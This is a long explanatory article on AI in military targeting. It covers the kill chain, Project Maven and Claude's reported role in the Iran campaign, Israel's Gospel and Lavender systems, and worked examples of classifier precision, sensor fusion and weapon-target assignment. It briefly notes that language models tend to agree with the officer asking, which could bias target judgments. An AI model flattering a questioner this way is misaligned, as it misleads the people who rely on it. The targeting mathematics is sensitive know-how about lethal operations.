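# AI in military targeting: the ethics of automating strike decisions by drones and warships

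## How a strike is decided, and where machines take part

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Computers have been used in it for decades, mostly to guide weapons and defend ships and bases against missiles. Over the past ten years, armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that searches satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other data for possible targets, ranks them and proposes a weapon for each. Some weapons can also pick a target and attack it without a person deciding on that particular strike.

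In the 2026 American air campaign against Iran, US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited AI in a sworn declaration with helping to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That average of about one target every three minutes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work in parallel and staffs prepare some targets long before a war.

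### The six steps of an attack

American forces break an attack into six steps, which they call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Johnson, Green and colleagues explain in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* that it is called a chain because a failure at any step can stop the attack. They divide the six steps into 28 functions to see where AI methods might help a warship's crew.

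In a simple example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a ground radar detects something that may be an enemy tank. Suppose the object is moving along the edge of a village.

To *find* is to notice the vehicle and decide whether it deserves a closer look. Under the targeting doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), staff may treat a detection as a potential target, keep examining it, or discard it and perhaps put it on the no-strike list. According to Amoussou (2026), the Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. People used to search for targets by looking at screens, and Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Software now does the first check, for instance by comparing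 satellite images and flagging changes. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, the monitoring group Airwars' account of a fictional strike that uses existing technologies, points out that such software can mistake ordinary changes for threats.

To *fix* the vehicle is to establish exactly where and what it is. Identification is difficult partly because recognizing a vehicle's type doesn't always show whose it is. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power think tank, gives the example of the Su-27 fighter, which both allies and adversaries of the United States fly. An analyst would compare the radar contact with video, radio emissions and signals from friendly transponders. Software can now combine those feeds and attach a label such as "tank" to the image. In POST's example, the system also alerts the commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to confirm the sighting.

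*Tracking* keeps that identity attached to the right object as it moves. Operators once did much of this by hand, holding a camera or radar on the vehicle. Software can now follow it from frame to frame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a list of problems for industry to solve, envisages AI that redirects drones to maintain surveillance. If the sensors lose the vehicle, someone has to identify it again. The danger is that nobody notices the loss. For example, the tank drives behind a barn, a tractor comes out the other side, and the tracking program treats them as the same vehicle.

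The *target* step contains the main decision. Staff check that attacking the vehicle would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force), and that no restriction protects the place. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, clear friendly forces out of the way and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this can take a long time. For targets known in advance, it takes days. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has detailed planning start 72 hours before a day's attacks, with about five daily orders at different stages at any one time. The commander of the 2011 air operation in Libya recalled that a single support center developed roughly three quarters of the targets and 90 percent of the weapon recommendations. Software can now rank candidate targets,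 match each with a nearby weapon and present the result as a target nomination, a proposal to attack someone or something.

Then forces *engage*. A commander transmits the order, and a crew has to receive it, understand it and fire. Forces are supposed to keep verifying the target up to and during the attack, in case the situation changes. This step has long been partly automated. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself to the coordinates it is given, even if they are the tractor's. Weapons that also choose what to hit are newer, at least against targets on a crowded battlefield.

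To *assess* is to find out what the attack did and whether to repeat it. Analysts compare pictures from before and after, now with help from military software. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) lists evaluating the effects of attacks among the present uses of AI in war, alongside planning and targeting. Under American doctrine, assessment begins with whether the weapon hit and how much physical damage it did, so a strike that destroyed a tractor mistaken for a target would count as a success at this stage. Collateral damage is assessed in a later phase.

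These steps overlap in practice, and an aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can carry out the first five alone. Their order still matters because each step uses the output of the one before. Johnson and colleagues note that a function in the chain can both inherit uncertainty and add to it. An officer who sees a red symbol marked "tank" may be unable to tell that the label began as a guess made with 70 percent confidence.

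### From chain to web

In a traditional kill chain, a particular sensor serves a particular weapon. An air-defense battery, for example, may have to find and track an aircraft with its own radar before it can fire, even when another unit's radar already sees it clearly. A kill web is a network in which any connected sensor can pass a target to any connected weapon. *From Kill Chain to Kill Web*, written for Defense.info by one of the people who developed the idea, distinguishes systems that share a picture of the situation from systems that share data good enough to fire on.

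POST describes how this might work for British forces. A warship detects drones heading for an island base and shoots down some of them. Data on the rest flows automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a nearby jet to intercept. Meanwhile, troops at the base see the same information and prepare their own defenses. The British plan sorts everything on the network into sensors, deciders and "effectors", which are mostly weapons.

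Armed forces want such networks for speed, since a process that takes an hour is too slow to hit a tank that stops for ten minutes. They also want them because losing one radar or data link can break a chain, whereas a web still has other routes. The Mitchell Institute argues that China has built its strategy around the chain's weakness, planning to jam data links and destroy sensors so that American attacks fail before anyone fires.

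Suppose a strike depends on six steps, each of which works nine times in ten, and failures are independent. The whole chain then works 0.9⁶ of the time, or about 53 percent. If every step has an equally reliable, independent backup, each fails only once in a hundred times, and the chain works 0.99⁶ of the time, or about 94 percent. Real failures are less independent, because one jammer can cut many links at once. The Mitchell Institute concedes that networks with such backups will remain open to attack and hard to manage, and it wants the Air Force to buy more aircraft that can complete the chain alone. The institute belongs to the Air Force Association, which may bias its advice. These percentages measure only whether an attack goes through, so the network would attack a misidentified target just as reliably.

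Governments are already adopting digital targeting systems. Ukraine's digital ministry credits its DELTA system with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Britain plans to spend at least £17 billion on its targeting web and supporting digital infrastructure between 2030 and 2035, according to the defense publisher Janes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US regional command already uses the Maven Smart System, a digital map and control platform made by Palantir, and that the Pentagon wants it at the center of its own effort to link sensors and shooters.

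### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Most of the software in the chain is decision-support software, which gathers data and recommends targets or actions, while a person gives the order. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

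Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support software in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Autonomous weapons act only while forces are carrying out a mission, whereas decision-support software is used in nearly every phase of targeting, including drawing up target lists days earlier. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, it can attack at once, but if decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person has to act on it before anyone dies.

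How much protection the approving officer provides depends on how carefully they check the software's output. Blanchard and Bruun warn of the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who does this becomes a "passive approver", and the software's recommendation in effect becomes the decision.

The line is also unclear for weapons that US policy calls "semi-autonomous", which may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade launching a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do,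 software is deciding which vehicles belonged to the group the operator selected.

Both kinds of system are in use. The ICRC (2026) reports that autonomous weapons already attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but it sees those limits loosening. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). So for now, AI contributes to the killing of people mainly through decision support, although diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons.

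### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human *on* the loop, the system can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers the last two. It expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

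Whether an operator is in or on the loop often depends on a setting or an order rather than the hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack alone, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still has to make the final call to engage or abort, which Just Security classes as in the loop. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which depend on the weapon and the situation. Britain's stated standard is "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to make the decision their own.

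The three positions describe who can intervene. People often treat them as a scale of safety, but someone with the power to intervene may judge badly or barely judge at all. In the fictional Airwars story, an analyst has to decide whether a man belongs to the enemy army. Software has scored the man seven out of ten, the threshold for membership, based on his contacts, movements and machine-translated posts. The analyst is formally in the loop, but he cannot read the original language and has three minutes, so he skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised a similar worry about time, warning that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI,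 also raises the concern that technology will drive human decisions when people and machines work at such different speeds.

People can also make grave mistakes without a recommendation from AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, made the decision to fire under severe time pressure and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Conversely, a system that fires by itself may have an easier task than the Airwars analyst when its target is a missile skimming toward a ship over empty sea, because few harmless things look like that. Judging a particular arrangement requires knowing what the person could see, how long they had, how often the software is wrong and what else was in the area, none of which can be inferred from the person's position in the loop.

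### Three legal duties

The ICRC states that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Three duties under this law govern every strike, and they bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, so it matters what a machine's score of seven out of ten means.

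*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a genuine military target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Legality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, so an unforeseen death does not by itself make a strike unlawful, and a reckless strike is still unlawful if civilians happen to escape harm.

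The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm down, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, a duty that is hard to meet with a weapon nobody can recall.

A strike can pass all of these checks and still leave three moral questions. Was the target rightly chosen, given the data and software that singled out this vehicle or man, and given who else was nearby? May a machine make that choice at all, even if it errs less often than a soldier would? And who answers for the driver's death if the vehicle was a tractor, when a programmer, an analyst and a commander each contributed part of the decision and each had some reason to trust the others?

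## How AI produces a target

AI can nominate targets using images, data about people, or intelligence reports. An image-recognition program labels objects in pictures. A scoring program uses phone records, contacts and movements to estimate how likely someone is to be a fighter. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarizes reports and ranks the targets they mention. Armed forces often combine these methods, which tend to make different kinds of errors.

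### Recognizing objects in images

An AI program analyzes a satellite picture or drone video and draws a box around part of the image, with a label such as "tank" and often a confidence score. The program learns from pictures that people have labeled, and training a single algorithm might take 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of the reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

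Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI program, and its first software reached Somalia in December 2017. The software examined each frame of video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered when it detected something in one frame and missed it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that it also marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. Even some of the project's supporters doubted that it would ever work, until it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had spotted.

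Mistakes are most likely when the scene differs from the training images. Manson's book describes models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, algorithms made mistakes when there was snow or when tanks had lost their turrets.

The confidence score can also be wrong. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time but gave its answers a confidence of 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that developers can easily photograph pedestrians from many angles, but not Chinese or Russian missiles, so they increasingly train on artificial pictures.

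Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. These percentages don't show whether the software mostly missed tanks or mostly labeled tractors as tanks, the error that puts farmers in danger.

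AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven may now do much better. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, gave a newer figure in 2026. He told Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and it covers missed targets but not false alarms.

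Correctly detecting a vehicle does not show whether the people inside are fighters. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim.

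### Maven, from drone video to Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over as the main company involved. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, wanted to go beyond video search and build a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Palantir turned this idea into the Maven Smart System.

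An Army corps first tried the system in August 2020, with poor results. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and American staff were using it to help Ukraine. The algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered new satellite images and asked their contractors to retrain the software overnight. Ukrainian attacks sometimes followed American detections within seconds.

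*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what the user sees. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects it, and the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result. Manson counted six points in this cycle where people had been involved, based on her reporting in 2023 and 2024. Computers were replacing people at three of those points and turning them into supervisors at a fourth, though a person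 still made the final decision to strike.

The war with Iran greatly expanded the use of Maven. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to figures Al-Monitor cites. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's total for the first 38 days as more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defense targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

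It is unclear how many of the 13,000 targets AI found. US Central Command has compiled lists of fixed targets over decades, and Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving ones. Manson, who reported that Maven was in use against Iran, cautions that the number of strikes on the first day was not necessarily due to AI.

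The evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them faster. Palantir describes the technology as critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi, using Airwars data on American strikes in Somalia, found no evidence that it reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars counted 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, then 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

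### Language models and the part played by Claude

A language model takes in text such as intelligence reports and captured documents, and sometimes lists of what image-recognition software has detected. It can return a summary, a ranked list or a plan of attack. Its typical error is a fluent answer that is false or leaves out something important. Breaking Defense reported on a US Air Force exercise in which human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets. AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, but not all ten would have worked. Manson notes that these models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks whether a building could be a headquarters may be too likely to get the answer that it could.

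Maven's language model has been Claude, made by Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on Claude's use, but Manson and others report that it was part of Maven during the Iran campaign.

Accounts of what Claude did there differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. Manson says that language models were speeding up the steps leading to a decision, not finding targets in images. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Klare attributes the ranking to Claude and Maven together. The Decoder, summarizing reports in the Guardian and The Washington Post, says that the system as a whole suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance.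 It attributes the legal evaluation to Palantir's software.

It seems well established that Claude processed text that people used in choosing targets. It is uncertain whether Claude or other software on the same platform did the ranking. Even if Claude only processed text, its work could affect who dies. For example, if its summary of a report on an old barracks omits that the building is now a clinic, an officer could approve the attack as a result.

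According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days. If her figures are right, Maven could process targets many times faster than the military attacked them.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used a program called the Gospel mainly to propose places to attack, and another called Lavender to identify people. The Washington Post described both in an investigation published 14 months into the Gaza war. The Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm learned to recognize a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former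 officer said that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Analysts vet the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day. That November the military said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. It also claimed that the system reduced civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called that claim unproven at best.

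Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to the Post's sources, the score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. The danger is that the program misidentifies civilians as members, because a militant's cousin may be in the same family chat group and civilians fleeing bombs often change address.

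Slang and code words cause further errors. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and an Israeli system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language software did not recognize important slang.

The army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, according to *‘Lavender’*, the 2024 +972 Magazine investigation that revealed the program. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets for air strikes. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when these people returned home, according to The Conversation. Nover puts Lavender's known error rate at 10 percent in *Israel’s lethal AI*. If this means that one in ten of the people flagged was not a militant, Lavender wrongly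 flagged about 3,700 people.

Accounts of how carefully people checked the names vary widely. Longreads (2024) quotes a source from the +972 investigation who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people with no confirmation at all. Checking 37,000 names would take a single officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 185,000 hours at five hours each.

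In its reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial that Lavender makes predictions is hard to reconcile with what three people familiar with the systems told the Post, which is that there was a score for likely membership. The claims about checking could both be true, since the IDF was describing its rules and the soldiers were describing what some units did. Most of the critics are anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to test, but two separate news investigations reached similar conclusions.

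### How many of the people flagged are fighters

Judging a program like this requires knowing how common fighters are in the population. Suppose that 30,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in a territory are fighters. A classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, finds 90 percent of them, or 27,000. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 970,000, or 9,700 civilians. Its precision, the share of those flagged who are fighters, is 27,000 divided by 36,700, or about 74 percent.

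The developer could truthfully say that the program clears 99 percent of civilians. Yet more than a quarter of the names on the list would be civilians, because there are so many more civilians than fighters to begin with. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of civilians whom the program wrongly flags:

| False-positive rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
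|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27,000 | 97,000 | about 22% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 74% |
| 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | about 97% |

To reach 90 percent precision, the program could wrongly flag only about 0.3 percent of civilians. The middle row happens to produce a list about as long as the one reported for Lavender, but the row's inputs are invented, and Lavender's real false-positive rate is not public.

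Precision also depends on how common fighters are in the local population. If there were only 3,000 fighters among the million adults, the classifier with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, and its precision would fall to about 21 percent. An army that tests a classifier in a militant stronghold and then uses it in a quiet town could therefore badly overestimate its precision.

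Someone also has to choose the score at which a person goes on the list. Lowering the score catches more fighters but also flags more civilians, and a commander who is running out of targets may be tempted to lower it. Counting the civilians flagged by mistake is difficult, because the army would need to know who the fighters really are. If the army checks the program only against its own files, it will mark the program correct whenever the program repeats an error in those files.

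More checking can help if it uses new information. A second source might remove many of the 9,700 civilians in the example. Confirming only that each person is male would remove the women but leave every man the program wrongly flagged.

### Whether a probability can make someone a target

The IDF states the legal rule that members of an organized armed group and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets. The rule concerns what a person is or does. A score can be evidence of that, as an informant's report can, but even a score of 95 out of 100 does not change a civilian's legal status.

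Soldiers are rarely certain, and a law that required certainty would rule out almost every attack. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Defenders of scoring can therefore argue that a high enough probability should be sufficient, whether it comes from an informant or an algorithm. If the algorithm is right more often, refusing to use it would put more civilians at risk.

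Critics can reply that the kind of evidence matters. If a commander knows only that 97 of the 100 men in an apartment block are fighters, each man is 97 percent likely to be one, as in the bottom row of the table. It would still seem wrong to shoot the first man who walks out of the door, because the commander has no evidence about him in particular. Lavender's reported inputs do concern the individual, but being in a chat group or moving house is very different from carrying a weapon. One soldier told the Post that some of the troops worried that nobody had confirmed whether the people flagged were still active members.

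Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to kill a civilian by reasonable mistake. On one view, only a person's own part in a threat can make it just to kill them, so the civilian is wronged however strong the evidence was, although the officer may have an excuse. On another view, the officer acts rightly if the evidence was good enough at the time, but how good it must be depends on the circumstances. A soldier under fire may have one second to decide, while an analyst looking at a man asleep at home usually has time to find out more. The legal duty to take feasible precautions also supports using that time to check.

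Approving a whole list is also different from approving one name. In the example with a precision of 74 percent, an officer who considers a single person might reasonably believe he is a fighter. A commander who authorizes attacks on all 36,700 people can be practically certain of authorizing the deaths of thousands of civilians, even before counting anyone nearby. Using the score to decide whom to investigate is much easier to justify.

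### Comparing AI with human analysts

Human analysts make serious mistakes too. According to the figures published in 2024, they misidentified or missed about 16 percent of objects. Former officials told Albergotti that people working with outdated information, not AI, were to blame for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to older disasters, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Rejecting AI for making errors would be unfair if the people it replaces make more.

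Comparisons between software and people have to involve the same task. Software may be better at noticing a new wall in thousands of satellite images and worse at understanding a joke in an intercepted call. One Israeli audit found that a language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

The number of targets also matters. By Kohavi's figures, the Gospel produced targets 730 times as fast as analysts had. Even if it were wrong half as often as they were, it would produce 365 times as many wrong nominations. Supporters reply that speed can save lives overall. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the IDF briefed on its AI in 2021, told the Post that finding enemy capabilities faster would make a war shorter and less deadly. That is possible, but when the Post published this argument, the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months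 and the Gaza health authorities had counted 45,000 deaths, including civilians and fighters.

A person and a program could do better together than either alone if they tend to make different mistakes. The analyst in Somalia had missed the man in the bushes, but an analyst who knows a village might recognize a supposed militant as the local plumber. However, officers need to know which suggestions came from the software to give them the right weight. According to the Post, analysts using the Israeli system could look up the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

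## How information travels between databases, sensors and weapons

After a person or program proposes a target, the proposal usually passes through several computer systems before anyone acts on it. A satellite image, an informant's report and an old database entry may all concern the same building but be stored on separate networks. Before a kill web can pass a target to a weapon, its software must identify which reports describe the same thing. Errors can also pass through these systems, and an error looks better established each time another system repeats it.

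### Merging reports into one picture

Data fusion means combining reports from different sources. Suppose a ground radar and a drone both detect the vehicle at the edge of the village. Software first converts the two reports to the same map coordinates and adjusts them to the same moment. The time adjustment is needed because a vehicle traveling at 10 meters a second covers 300 meters if the sightings are half a minute apart.

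The software then estimates whether the reports describe one vehicle or two by comparing the distance between the reported positions with each sensor's usual error. If the radar is typically off by 100 meters and the drone by 20, reports 26 meters apart could easily come from the same vehicle, while reports 600 meters apart probably come from two.

When reports seem to match, the software joins them into a single track, a running record of one object's position, course and identity. It averages the reported positions, giving more weight to the better sensor. A standard method weights each report by one divided by the square of its typical error. If the radar's typical error is 100 meters and the drone's is 20 meters, the drone's report counts 25 times as much. If the radar places the vehicle 520 meters east of a church and the drone places it 494 meters east, the combined estimate is (520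 + 25 × 494) ÷ 26, or 495 meters. Its typical error is 19.6 meters, slightly less than the drone's alone.

Software that matches sensor reports to objects can make two kinds of error. It can merge two vehicles into one track, so that a tractor gets a tank's label. It can also fail to recognize that two reports describe the same tank, which puts a second tank on the map, and someone may fire at whatever is there. Link 16, the main data link of NATO forces, limits duplicates by making one unit, normally the one with the best data, responsible for reporting each object. Misidentification can also endanger a force's own side, as when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy fighter jet in December 2024.

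Targeting data ranges from tracks of moving vehicles, which may last only minutes, to records of buildings, which can stay in use for decades. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number up to date. Maven draws on satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other feeds, according to Albergotti, so its users can see a great deal on one screen. But a discovery that an analyst records in another system may never appear there.

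### Matching weapons to targets

The job of matching targets with the available munitions belongs to a specialist called a weaponeer, as Defense One (2026) sets out, although software can now propose the matches. Mathematicians have studied this task since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem, and its standard form is:

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here *j* stands for a target and *i* for a type of weapon. Vⱼ is the value of destroying target *j*, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of such weapons the plan assigns to it, which cannot exceed the stock. So 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the target survives one weapon, and the product Π is the chance that it survives all of them. Multiplying this product by Vⱼ and adding up over all targets gives the total value the attacker should expect to remain undestroyed. The best plan minimizes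 this total.

For example, a commander has two missiles, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. The commander's staff value the enemy's radar at 10 and its command post at 6.

| Plan | Radar value left | Command post value left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both missiles at the radar | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| One missile at each | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Both missiles at the command post | 10 | 0.54 | 10.54 |

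The best plan is to fire one missile at each target. If the staff value the command post at 2 instead of 6, and the missiles and targets stay the same, firing both missiles at the radar leaves 2.9 and firing one at each target leaves 3.6, so both should go to the radar. Ten missiles and ten targets allow ten billion possible plans, and for large problems computers often find a good plan without proving that it is the best.

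The value of a target, Vⱼ, depends on the commander's situation, and no sensor measures it. A commander whose ships are about to pass through a strait may give a coastal missile battery a much higher value than a commander whose ships are elsewhere would. Software can suggest the values, but only from rules, examples or goals that people have given it, and someone who accepts its ranking is still choosing what matters in the war.

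The formula also leaves out civilians. Suppose the command post is on the ground floor of an apartment building, and a missile there would probably kill five residents. The best plan stays the same unless someone adds a penalty for each expected death. With the command post valued at 6, sending one missile at each target scores 2.1 points more than sending both at the radar. A penalty of 0.3 per death reduces that lead by 1.5 points, so the best plan still includes striking the apartment building. At 0.5 per death, the penalty is 2.5 points, and both missiles go to the radar. The staff could instead forbid any attack on the building by putting it on a no-strike list, but such a list protects only the places on it.

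The standard formula also gives no reason to hold fire. Each additional missile with some chance of destroying something valuable slightly reduces the total value expected to survive, so the best plan uses every available missile unless someone adds a penalty for using missiles or harming people.

The values also depend on the labels being right. If a database lists a school as a naval building, the school receives a naval building's value, and the software may assign an accurate missile to it. A more careful formula would multiply Vⱼ by the probability that the label is correct and subtract the harm expected if it is wrong. The software can do this only if it receives that probability along with the label.

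Finally, multiplying the chances of survival assumes that missiles fail independently. In the example, two missiles leave the radar standing 9 percent of the time. But suppose that the coordinates are wrong 20 percent of the time, so that both missiles miss, and that each missile hits 87.5 percent of the time when the coordinates are right. One missile still succeeds 70 percent of the time, but two now leave the radar standing 21 percent of the time. The second missile helps much less because it uses the same coordinates as the first.

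### When two reports are really one

Cross-checking is much weaker than it appears when reports draw on the same source. Suppose that an intelligence report on whether a building is military or civilian is wrong 5 percent of the time. If a second report is equally reliable and fully independent, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), or for two or three of every 1,000 buildings. If both reports draw on one source, they are right or wrong together, so both are wrong for 50 of every 1,000. If half of the second reports are copies and the other half are independent, both are wrong for about 26.

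An officer looking at the screen sees two sources in agreement whether they are independent or both repeat the same report. An analyst may record a judgment in a database, and it can then be repeated in a briefing, on a map, and finally in a language model's summary of all three. Someone who consults the briefing, the map and the summary may believe they have checked the database entry three times.

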